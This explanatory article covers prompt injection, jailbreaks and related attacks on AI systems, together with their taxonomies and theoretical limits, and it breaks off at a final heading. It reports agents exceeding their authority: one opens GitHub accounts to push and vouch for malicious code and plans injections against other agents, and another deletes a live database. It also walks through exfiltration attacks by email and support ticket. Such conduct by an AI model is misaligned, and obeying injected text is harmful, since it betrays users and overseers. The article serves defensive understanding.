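# Attacks on AI systems through the model's outputs and behaviour

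## How AI systems are attacked through what they read and do

Attackers can harm an AI system's users or owner through the model's ordinary behaviour: the text it takes in, the text it puts out, and the actions other software takes based on that output. They do not need to break into a server, copy the model or tamper with its training. Someone who plants a sentence on a web page may change what a chatbot tells the next person who asks about that page. A persistent customer may get a company's assistant to print its confidential instructions. Researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers since at least 2013 and on large language models since 2022. The attacks can do more harm now that companies have connected models to mailboxes, code repositories and web browsers.

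### The parts of a deployed system

The core of an AI system is its model, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that the developer sets during training. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so the answer grows one token at a time. The model's context is all the text, images and tool results it processes when producing an output.

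Much of a model's context does not come from the user. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how commercial software assembles it. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, for example to act as a concise financial assistant. The software adds the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the result of each call. Many systems also retrieve web pages, emails, product reviews or support tickets before answering. Material that someone other than the user or developer may have written is untrusted content, and it enters the same stream of tokens as everything else.

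A tool call is text that the model writes in an agreed format to name a function, such as one that searches a mailbox, and supply its inputs. The surrounding program recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A model connected to tools that let it act is called an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes agents as a loop of this kind, in which each output helps to build the next input. A web page that the agent fetches at one step can therefore influence every later step.

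Some systems also have memory, which consists of notes that the software saves and puts back into the context later. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker's instructions can get copied into memory and so outlast the conversation in which they arrived. The software that uses the model's output may only display the text in a chat window, but it may also insert the text into a web page or turn it into a command that runs without a human watching. In either of the last two cases, a bad sentence can do real damage. Developers often add safeguards, which are protections outside the model such as filters on inputs and outputs.

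### How behaviour becomes an attack surface

NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. In a web service, these include login pages and file uploads. An AI system's attack surface also includes every route by which an attacker can influence the model's context and every output from which an attacker can learn something.

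Steering is the most direct use of that surface. Anyone who can add text to the model's context can try to change its output. NIST distinguishes query access, where the attacker sends requests to the model, from resource control, where the attacker edits a document or web page that the model will later read. Neither requires control over the weights or the training data. The harm depends on what the system can do. OpenAI analyses its agents in terms of sources, which are ways to influence the system, and sinks, which are capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. An assistant that can send messages or follow links has more sinks than one that only writes text, and blocking a sink can limit the damage even when the steering works.

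A user's questions may also lead a model to reveal its system prompt, a private document in its context or a passage it memorised in training. An attacker who collects many outputs can copy some of the model's abilities or recover some of its internal details, which is called model extraction. This can be hard for the owner to detect because the answers an attacker collects can look exactly like those a paying customer receives.

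A model's behaviour is also partly predictable. Developers typically serve the same model to many people, so an attacker can look for a weakness on their own account and then use it against someone else. If the attacker knows which error a model tends to make, they can prepare for it in advance.

### Attacks, accidents and misconduct

An attack requires someone who arranges inputs, or gathers outputs, to get a result that the system's owner or user does not want. Many bad outputs involve no attacker. Shortly after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, unsettling replies led the company to limit the bot's conversations with users. Greshake and colleagues list this among several incidents that "occurred without any adversarial prompting". The software developer Simon Willison makes the same distinction for coding agents in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*,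 a blog archive. An agent may delete the wrong files or clear a production database by accident, but Willison worries more about someone hiding malicious instructions in the content the agent reads.

When an agent does something that looks deliberate, it is harder to say whether the event counts as an attack through behaviour, because the answer depends on whose system is being considered. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents on hacking exercises. It gave them live internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the open internet across 122 attempts. As Willison recounts, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's project. It then created a second account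 to vouch for the code. The agent was trying to solve its exercise, and the institute's account does not attribute its actions to an outsider's instructions. The institute therefore faced misconduct by its own system, while the project's maintainers faced an attack. The agent also planned a prompt injection against other people's coding agents.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in training, while condensing its earlier work to save space, added a paragraph of instructions to its own summary that released it from the role of an ordinary chatbot. The paragraph looked like an injection, but no outsider had written it. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards and said such additions were extremely rare. Suspicious text in a model's context does not prove that there was an attacker, so anyone counting attacks has to trace where the text came from.

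### Who attacks and who suffers

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who sends input directly to the model to override its developer's instructions. The victim is usually the company that runs the service. The attack may expose its system prompt or use its tools in ways the company never meant to allow.

A jailbreak also comes from the user, but its purpose is to get the model to produce what its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. Any harm tends to fall on people outside the conversation. NIST calls this goal "misuse enablement" and lists it beside the older security concerns of disrupted service, corrupted output and stolen information. A single input can override a system prompt and get past a refusal at the same time, so the categories overlap.

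In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The instructions take effect when someone else's request brings that content into the model's context, so the attacker never has to use the application. NIST notes that in many cases the person harmed is the system's own user. A provider can ban an account that keeps sending jailbreaks, but this doesn't work against indirect injection because the account in the logs belongs to the victim.

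Classifying attacks by attacker, rather than by who entered the text, settles some ambiguous cases. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains instructions. The user enters the text, but the website's owner is the attacker, so this is indirect injection.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines "prompt injection" more narrowly, as instructions from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares the attack to phishing. This definition excludes direct prompt injection, so a company that reports progress against "prompt injection" may be reporting on indirect attacks alone.

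### An email assistant, step by step

A published example shows the parts working together. It comes from a public red-teaming competition, an event in which people attack systems with the owners' consent in order to find weaknesses, and appears in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model outputs a tool call, and the program fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's context. One message is about a critical deadline. Another looks like marketing, but its body contains instructions meant for the assistant. If the attack succeeds, the model outputs another tool call that marks the deadline message as read. It then writes a normal-looking summary of the inbox that omits that message. The user sees nothing wrong and may miss the deadline.

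The attack required no break-in, since the email arrived normally and the tool worked as designed. In OpenAI's terms, the source was the inbox, which strangers can write to, and the sink was the ability to change a message's status. The harmful action was also close to the assistant's task, since email assistants normally mark messages as read. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose actions of this kind and put particular emphasis on concealment. Most interfaces record tool calls, but the records are long and complicated, and users tend to look only at the final reply.

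Researchers measure how often such attacks work with the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. They have to define what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a separate judge scored the visible reply on criteria that included whether it concealed the attack. The rate in those scenarios therefore excludes attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action but told the user about it.

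A success rate depends just as much on its denominator. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Both figures are correct, but they aren't comparable, and published rates from different studies often use different denominators like these.

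A success rate also doesn't measure how often attacks happen in the world. The competitors could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would have to find out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because although these advantages raise the success rate, NIST warns that evaluations can also miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

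### Where the terms come from

Research on these attacks began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

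*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation of why such examples exist. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can shift each value by at most a tiny amount ε can choose the direction of each shift so that they all push the total the same way. If the weights have an average size of *m*, the total can move by ε × *m* × *n*. Because an image has so many values, the total can change a lot even when each shift is too small to see. On handwritten digits that people could still read, one of the paper's networks got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the same kind of network on altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Theoretical work on the problem continues, for example in *Most Convolutional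 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Language models made attacks easier because they can follow instructions in plain English, including an attacker's. Preamble, an American AI security startup, noticed this in GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the vulnerability to OpenAI privately on 3 May 2022 and published its report on 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, identifies Preamble's report as the first.

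By then, Preamble's staff and a Tufts University researcher had described the flaw as a new kind of adversarial example in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They also tried 40 handwritten attacks on three smaller models and reported success rates between 42.5% and 67.5%. These results are weaker evidence of injection than the GPT-3 finding, because the smaller models fill in a missing word from the words around it. A planted word could therefore change their output even if they weren't following an instruction.

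On 11 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside published examples of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task because the text to be translated contained instructions to do something else. A day later, Willison's blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, but Willison's post popularised it. The name is modelled on SQL injection, an attack on databases that works when a program pastes a user's text into a command. Programs built on GPT-3 similarly joined the developer's instructions and the user's text into one string.

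In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* distinguished two aims an attacker might have. Goal hijacking diverts the model from its assigned task, and prompt leaking gets it to disclose its instructions. Simple handwritten inputs achieved both against GPT-3, so attackers needed little skill.

All this work assumed that the attacker was the user. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not estimate how often it would succeed. It allowed an attacker to reach other people's systems remotely. They compared a model processing a stranger's web page to a computer running a stranger's code, a familiar danger in computer security.

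## How these attacks differ from attacks on servers, weights and training

A behavioural attack works through the model's context and answers. Other attacks target the infrastructure (the servers, databases and accounts around the model), the weights, or the training pipeline (the data and code that produce the weights). An attacker may combine several kinds in one operation, but each requires different access and a different fix.

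### Four targets compared

| | Behaviour | Infrastructure | Weights | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A user account, or a place to put text the model will read | A stolen login or a software flaw | The stored model file, or permission to modify the model | A way to add or change training data, labels or code |
| What the attack alters | The context, or nothing if the attacker only collects answers | Files, databases or settings, or nothing if the intruder only copies | The model's numbers, or nothing if the thief only copies | The weights that the developer's own training produces |
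| How long the effect lasts | One answer or one conversation, but longer if the text stays in memory or in a source the model keeps reading | Until the operator removes the intruder and closes the gap | Until the owner restores a clean file, though nobody can recall a stolen copy | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Trace | Conversations and tool calls that can look like ordinary use | Login, network and file records | Access records, and a file that no longer matches the original | A few bad examples in a very large dataset |
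| Who can fix it | The company running the application can limit the damage, and the model's developer can train it to resist | Whoever operates the servers | Whoever hosts the model | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model |

The effects of training attacks can be hard to remove. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites research in which some backdoors survived both later fine-tuning (further training for a specific use) and additional safety training.

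A record of an attack through a model's behaviour is hard to interpret, even when someone has kept one. A model may answer the same input differently each time, so a saved answer proves little by itself. *Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, recommends storing the input and the model version along with the output. For agents, it also recommends recording every tool call and every write to memory.

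Who can repair a flaw depends on how the company obtained its model. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* covers three common arrangements. A company that uses a hosted model is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved documents, tool permissions and monitoring. If it runs someone else's model on its own machines, it must also protect the model file. If it trains or adapts a model, it is also responsible for the training data. A company using a hosted model therefore can't repair a flaw in the weights, but it can limit what the model can access.

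### One leak by four routes

Suppose an attacker wants a company's customer records. The company has a support assistant that reads incoming tickets, looks up customer records and sends replies. The company has also fine-tuned the assistant's model on old support conversations.

To attack through the model's behaviour, the attacker submits a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When the assistant processes the ticket, it looks up other customers' details and puts them in a reply to the attacker. The database receives a permitted request from an authorised program. OWASP, drawing on Willison, lists three conditions for such a leak: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the system can send data out.

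Through the infrastructure, the attacker logs into the database with a stolen password and copies the records. The model plays no part.

An attacker who copies the model's weights can question the model on a private machine until it reproduces details it memorised from the conversations it was trained on. The attacker gets only what the model memorised, which may be a small part of those conversations, but the company can't see the questions or limit their number.

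In an attack on training, the attacker slips examples into the fine-tuning data so that a certain input later makes the assistant disclose records. Someone still has to supply that input after the company deploys the model.

A fix for one of the four leaks can be useless against another, even though they may all look the same to the customers. Changing the database password stops the intruder who stole it but does nothing about the malicious ticket. Restricting the assistant to the record of the customer it is currently serving limits the damage from the ticket and the backdoor, but doesn't help against the stolen password or the copied model.

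### How NIST sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by five properties, including the type of system (predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, such as a chatbot) and the stage of the system's life cycle (training or deployment).

A third property is the attacker's goal. The taxonomy groups the older security concerns into availability (disrupted service), integrity (corrupted output) and privacy (stolen information), and adds misuse enablement for generative AI. "Privacy" is broader here than in everyday speech because it includes the secrecy of the model's weights and design.

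The fourth is the attacker's capabilities. Someone attacking generative AI may have query access, resource control, or control of the training data or the model. The last property is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between.

In these terms, the malicious ticket is an attack on a generative system at deployment, and its goal is to compromise privacy. The attacker needs to control one resource, the ticket, and may have only black-box knowledge. Poisoning the fine-tuning data serves the same goal, but the attacker must control training data and later have some way to supply the triggering input.

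An attacker can use the same method for different goals. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four goals, so the term describes how an attacker got in, but not what they wanted.

The taxonomy deliberately covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies. It therefore excludes copying the customer database with a stolen password. A company that used the taxonomy as its only checklist would miss this route, which may be the simplest of the four.

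### Where OWASP and MITRE draw the lines

OWASP divides threats by whether the attacker works through the model. In input threats, the attacker sends inputs to a deployed model and receives its outputs. Development-time threats arise while a team gathers data and builds or obtains the model. A third group contains other threats to the running system.

This division includes some conventional break-ins that NIST leaves out, such as the theft of a running model's weights, which OWASP AI Exchange lists under *Runtime conventional security threats*. The guide still concentrates on assets specific to AI, and gives an ordinary user database as an example of what other guides already cover. It also distinguishes a harm from the method used to cause it. For example, training data can leak because someone hacks the database that holds it, or because someone gives the finished model a person's data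 and infers from the details of the output whether that person was in the training set.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, arranges its ATLAS catalogue of attacks by the steps of an operation, which it calls tactics. The July 2026 release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, credential theft, exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. The catalogue includes both stolen passwords and prompt injections because an intruder may use both.

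That arrangement helps investigators reconstruct what happened. MITRE's researchers mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, as sequences of ATLAS techniques. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the aim was to find the techniques attackers rely on, where a defender might interrupt the sequence. The catalogue is also growing quickly. MITRE (2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

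The same word can cover different events in different catalogues. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as something a user does by prompting, and treat removing refusals by retraining the model as a separate attack. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, includes both. A count of jailbreaks under MITRE's definition could therefore include cases where people downloaded an openly released model and edited its weights, which are little evidence of how well a hosted chatbot resists its users. Likewise, D3FEND's *Extract LLM System Prompt* includes both persuading a model to reveal its instructions and reading them from a configuration file, although only persuasion is an attack through the model's behaviour.

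### Why Cisco merged prompt injection with jailbreaks

According to the security company HiddenLayer, "prompt injection" originally meant only attacks on an application built on a model, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own refusals.

The network-equipment company Cisco separated prompt injection from jailbreaking in its first taxonomy, published in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Prompt injection comes under an objective called Goal Hijacking, and jailbreaking is an objective of its own. The report's comparison with rival frameworks needs some caution. It gives Cisco full marks on all seven criteria and MITRE ATLAS a "No" for multiple agents and tools, but ATLAS entries on the abuse of agents' tools date from September 2025, three months before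 the report. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on 14 additions about agents.

Nine months after the first version, Cisco put jailbreaks under Goal Hijacking too. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* says this was because researchers disagree about how to label the hardest cases, and many techniques serve both purposes. Cisco trains detectors on labelled examples, and if people label similar inputs inconsistently, the detector learns a distinction that isn't reliably there. The lower levels of the taxonomy still record where the input came from and which defences apply.

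The merger makes sense for a filter that only has to decide whether an input is hostile. It is less helpful for deciding whether to ban an account, because the account may belong to the victim. The lower levels therefore have to provide much of the detail needed to tell attackers from victims. OWASP's contributors also use "goal hijacking" differently, for a possible result of prompt injection.

Cisco filled the vacated place with a new class, Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go wrong with no identifiable outside instruction. An agent may exceed its authority, drift to a different goal, or game the measure of its success. Cisco's example of exceeding authority is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to make changes. If a user, a tool's response or a poisoned document supplied the new direction, the event belongs under Goal Hijacking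 instead. The label therefore depends on how thorough the investigation was, because an apparent drift is reclassified as hijacking if an analyst finds the document that caused it.

### Border cases

An assistant might read a malicious page on Monday and save a note from it that changes an answer in an unrelated conversation on Friday. The weights don't change, so this isn't an attack on training, though the effect persists like one. OWASP's contributors relate manipulation within a conversation to prompt injection, and link stored memory to data poisoning when the memory serves as something like training data. ATLAS includes memory among the ways to poison an agent's context. That fits the repair better, because deleting the note ends its direct influence without retraining the model. If the attacker broke into the memory store to write the note, the operator also has an infrastructure breach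 to repair.

Tool descriptions raise a similar problem, because a dishonest supplier can hide instructions in them that then enter the model's context. The attack arrives through the supply chain, since the victim installed a bad component, but it works as an indirect prompt injection, since a third party's text steers the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies such attacks as supply-chain attacks if the compromise is in place before the agent starts. But a supplier may change a description later, and a digital signature shows who supplied the text without showing that it is honest. Defenders therefore need to check both the supplier and what the model does after reading the description.

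A web page can fall into two of NIST's categories, depending on how it is used. If an assistant retrieves the page while answering a question, the page's author has resource control, and the attack is an indirect prompt injection. If a developer collects the page for training, the author has some control over training data, and the attack is data poisoning. The author may not know which will happen, and both may. Taking the page down stops assistants from retrieving it, except from saved copies, but does not change a model already trained on it.

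An operation that uses stolen credentials can include both a conventional attack and an attack through the model's behaviour. Stealing a password or a session cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in, is conventional. So is using it to read old conversations, since the model doesn't have to produce anything. But MITRE ATLAS also describes an intruder who uses stolen access keys to add instructions to a victim's conversation. Those instructions still influence the model's answers when the real user returns, which makes this later stage an attack through behaviour. Revoking the keys locks out the intruder but leaves the instructions in place, so the operator also has to remove them from the conversation.

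### The seven-layer model

Chu proposes sorting attacks on agents into seven layers, based on where a defender would have to act: the trained model, its reasoning and plans, its memory, its tools, its communication with other agents, the ecosystem of installed components, and governance, which includes logs and oversight. A second scale classifies attacks by the delay between planting them and their effect, which may come within one run of the model, later in the same session, or in a future session. A fourth class has no time limit and includes slow drift and backdoors that wait for a trigger.

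This grid separates attacks that can share OWASP's label "prompt injection", such as a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent and a computer-optimised string that defeats one model's refusals. Chu assigns these two to different layers because authenticating messages between agents may help against the spreading jailbreak but does nothing to stop the string.

Chu placed 116 papers on the grid, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Only nine of these were among the slower attacks on the top three layers. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because one person classified all the papers and the search left out most vendor advisories and hacking conference talks, where researchers often report flaws in installed components. The survey's tally of defences is also inconsistent. Chu finds seven cells with no published defence and says that three of them contain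 documented attacks, but places six papers, including demonstrations of attacks, in a fourth undefended cell, the one for dormant flaws in weights.

Chu's boldest claim is that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack at another. The proof is short. Let *X* be the data that a detector at one layer can see, and suppose its alarm depends on *X* alone. Suppose also that an attack at another layer leaves the probability distribution of *X* unchanged. Then

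Pr(alarm during the attack) = Pr(alarm with no attack).

If a monitor of outgoing email raises false alarms in 1% of normal sessions, and an attack doesn't change the outgoing email, the monitor will raise an alarm in 1% of attacked sessions too.

The mathematics is correct, but the result follows almost entirely from the assumptions. In the main text, Chu assumes that the layers have separate kinds of data and that the attacker's material enters at only one of them. These assumptions don't imply that data at the other layers stays the same. For example, a malicious ticket enters through a tool, changes the plan the model writes, and then changes the email it sends. Chu's appendix addresses this by defining the attack as one that leaves the distribution at the other layers unchanged. It also excludes effects that the agent itself carries between layers. The theorem therefore doesn't cover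 indirect prompt injection as it normally works, because the attack usually depends on those effects.

The claim is therefore too strong in practice. The email monitor may catch the malicious ticket's consequences without inspecting the ticket. According to the main text, a control also cannot *block* an attack at another layer, but a rule against sending customer records to outside addresses could do so whether the instruction came from a ticket, a memory or a backdoor. Chu argues that most deployed defences cover a single layer. Even so, five of the 15 classes of defence in the survey span two layers, and Chu's governance layer is meant to observe all the others.

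OWASP's *Input threats* recommends this kind of cross-checking. It advises operators to compare an agent's records with login and permission records, and to watch for sensitive operations after the agent retrieves outside content. It also recommends that operators be able to cut off an agent's credentials and tools without the agent's cooperation. These recommendations come with no measured detection rates, but they describe ways to notice or stop an attack that began elsewhere.

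A narrower version of Chu's claim does hold. A control cannot detect an attack that affects nothing it monitors. For example, a checksum, which shows whether a file has changed, can confirm that the model's weights are intact while the assistant is sending customer records to a stranger.

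## Theoretical reasons the weakness is hard to remove

### No enforced boundary between instructions and data

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, by using parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, instead of pasting the text into the command. The database engine then treats the text as data, whatever words it contains.

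In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. In the article's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence asking for approval. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but the model computes its next token from the whole sequence, and nothing in that computation prevents the hidden sentence from working as an instruction. Training can make the model more likely to follow the recruiter's instructions instead, but cannot guarantee it. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

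Developers label the parts of a model's context, for example by putting special tokens around each user message. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but not a hard security boundary, since the model has to learn what to do with them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports an experiment on how well models learn this. The researchers put identical text under different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify which speaker the model associated with the text, based on the model's internal activity. When the label and the writing style pointed to different speakers, style influenced that association more than the label did.

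Another way to test the argument is to build the missing marker into the model and see whether attacks stop. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how models represent data. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. For tokens that come from data, ASIDE takes these numbers two at a time and rotates each pair (*a*, *b*) by 90 degrees to get (−*b*, *a*). The software decides which tokens to rotate based on their source, so an attacker can't fake the marker through what they write.

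Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on data that contained no attacks. Compared with models that had only labels, average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on another. The missing marker therefore explains part of the weakness. But the remaining attacks worked even though the models had a reliable signal of which text was data. Unlike a database engine, which cannot run a value as a command, the models could still follow instructions in that text.

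Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the argument into a theorem. Suppose a detector examines a model's internal representation of some text and has to decide whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV).

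The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. The embeddings of individual words do overlap, because "help" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding words also shape the representation, Pant and colleagues have to assume some overlap. Their measurements on a small Llama model don't confirm this assumption, because the statistic they used can take similar values when there is no overlap.

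The rest of the proof concerns training. A developer can train on only a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can express the same content in endless ways, so good behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on others. This does not prove that a successful attack exists against every such model, although the paper concludes that "perfect prompt-injection prevention is impossible" within these architectures. When Pant and colleagues tried five known kinds of injection on two small models, neither model followed any of them. They also name ASIDE as an early example of the separation they recommend. Some attacks still worked against ASIDE, so a design that the theorem doesn't cover can still be vulnerable.

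Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not fully solve the problem, because users often want an assistant to act on instructions it finds in data. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a tool result that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored this instruction could not finish the task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore argues that whether an instruction inside data is an attack depends on whether the user authorised the resulting action.

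Some attacks also work without a recognisable command. An attacker's text can be mistaken for another part of the context, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats disguised instructions as only one category of this. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with pairs of professional-looking emails that differed in a single clause, which determined whether the agent should act. The injection detector Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector would have to know what the user had authorised to do better.

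### The confused deputy

An older name for this problem of authority in computer security is the confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for their own purposes. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

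Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and the user who ran it, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing file would not have had one for it.

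An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the user's authority over the mailbox, and it reads text from strangers. An ordinary tool call doesn't record whose words led to it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that, unlike the classical kind, they have no complete fix. This overstates the contrast a little, because capabilities took away authority the compiler should not have been using, without making it any better at interpreting what people intended, and designers can do the same to a model. David C himself recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do.

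The rule is harder to apply when the task depends on the stranger's text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The sender supplies the amount and account number, but the payment needs the user's authority. A capability could cap the amount or restrict payments to known accounts, but someone still has to judge whether the invoice is genuine. If the user leaves that to the model, an attacker can try to mislead it.

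### Willison's three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) sets out three conditions for data theft: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out. OWASP's guide draws on these conditions. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one blocks this kind of theft.

An agent without private data, such as one that browses the public web from an empty account, has no secrets to leak, but an attacker may still get it to give the user false information or misuse its tools. Removing untrusted content prevents more attacks, because strangers have nowhere to put their instructions. But it also rules out much of what people want assistants to do, since inboxes, shared documents and web pages all contain text by other people.

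Blocking an agent from sending data out lets it keep reading both private data and strangers' text, but other kinds of damage remain possible. In the email attack that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the assistant hid an urgent message by marking it as read, which didn't require any data to leave the mailbox.

Willison lists flaws of this kind in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, beginning in April 2023, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the routes through which data could leave. Blocking every route takes care, because a request to load an image or a link for the user to click can also carry data. Users can also undo the protection by combining tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. One such connector, for GitHub, met all three conditions by itself,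 because it could read public issue reports, which strangers can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

### A formal limit on training

Willison's conditions describe what an attacker needs from the system, but not whether the model will comply. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training can make bad behaviour so rare that no prompt will bring it out. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊):

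P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and α is the ill-behaved source's share before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make α tiny. A prompt then changes the shares in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If a sentence is much more typical of the ill-behaved source, it raises that source's share in what comes next. Wolf and colleagues use β for the minimum average difference between the two sources per sentence, on a logarithmic scale. Each suitable sentence multiplies the odds by a factor of roughly e^β, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. They prove that there is a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved source, with a length in sentences of

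(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

where ε is the small gap in behaviour that remains. Take an α of two in a billion, a β of 5 and an ε of 0.1. The formula gives just under five sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two more.

Those values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, they used another model as a stand-in for the ill-behaved source and saw the predicted shift after about three sentences. A protective system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. In the theory, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the protective one, so limiting input length could help.

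The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets. These conditions are stricter than the one in the paper's abstract, which applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability. A model whose bad sentences followed no consistent pattern might not meet them. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and it leaves out filters and operators who might end the conversation. Within those assumptions, it explains why making a behaviour very rare in ordinary use may not make it hard to bring out on purpose.

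### Formal limits on filters

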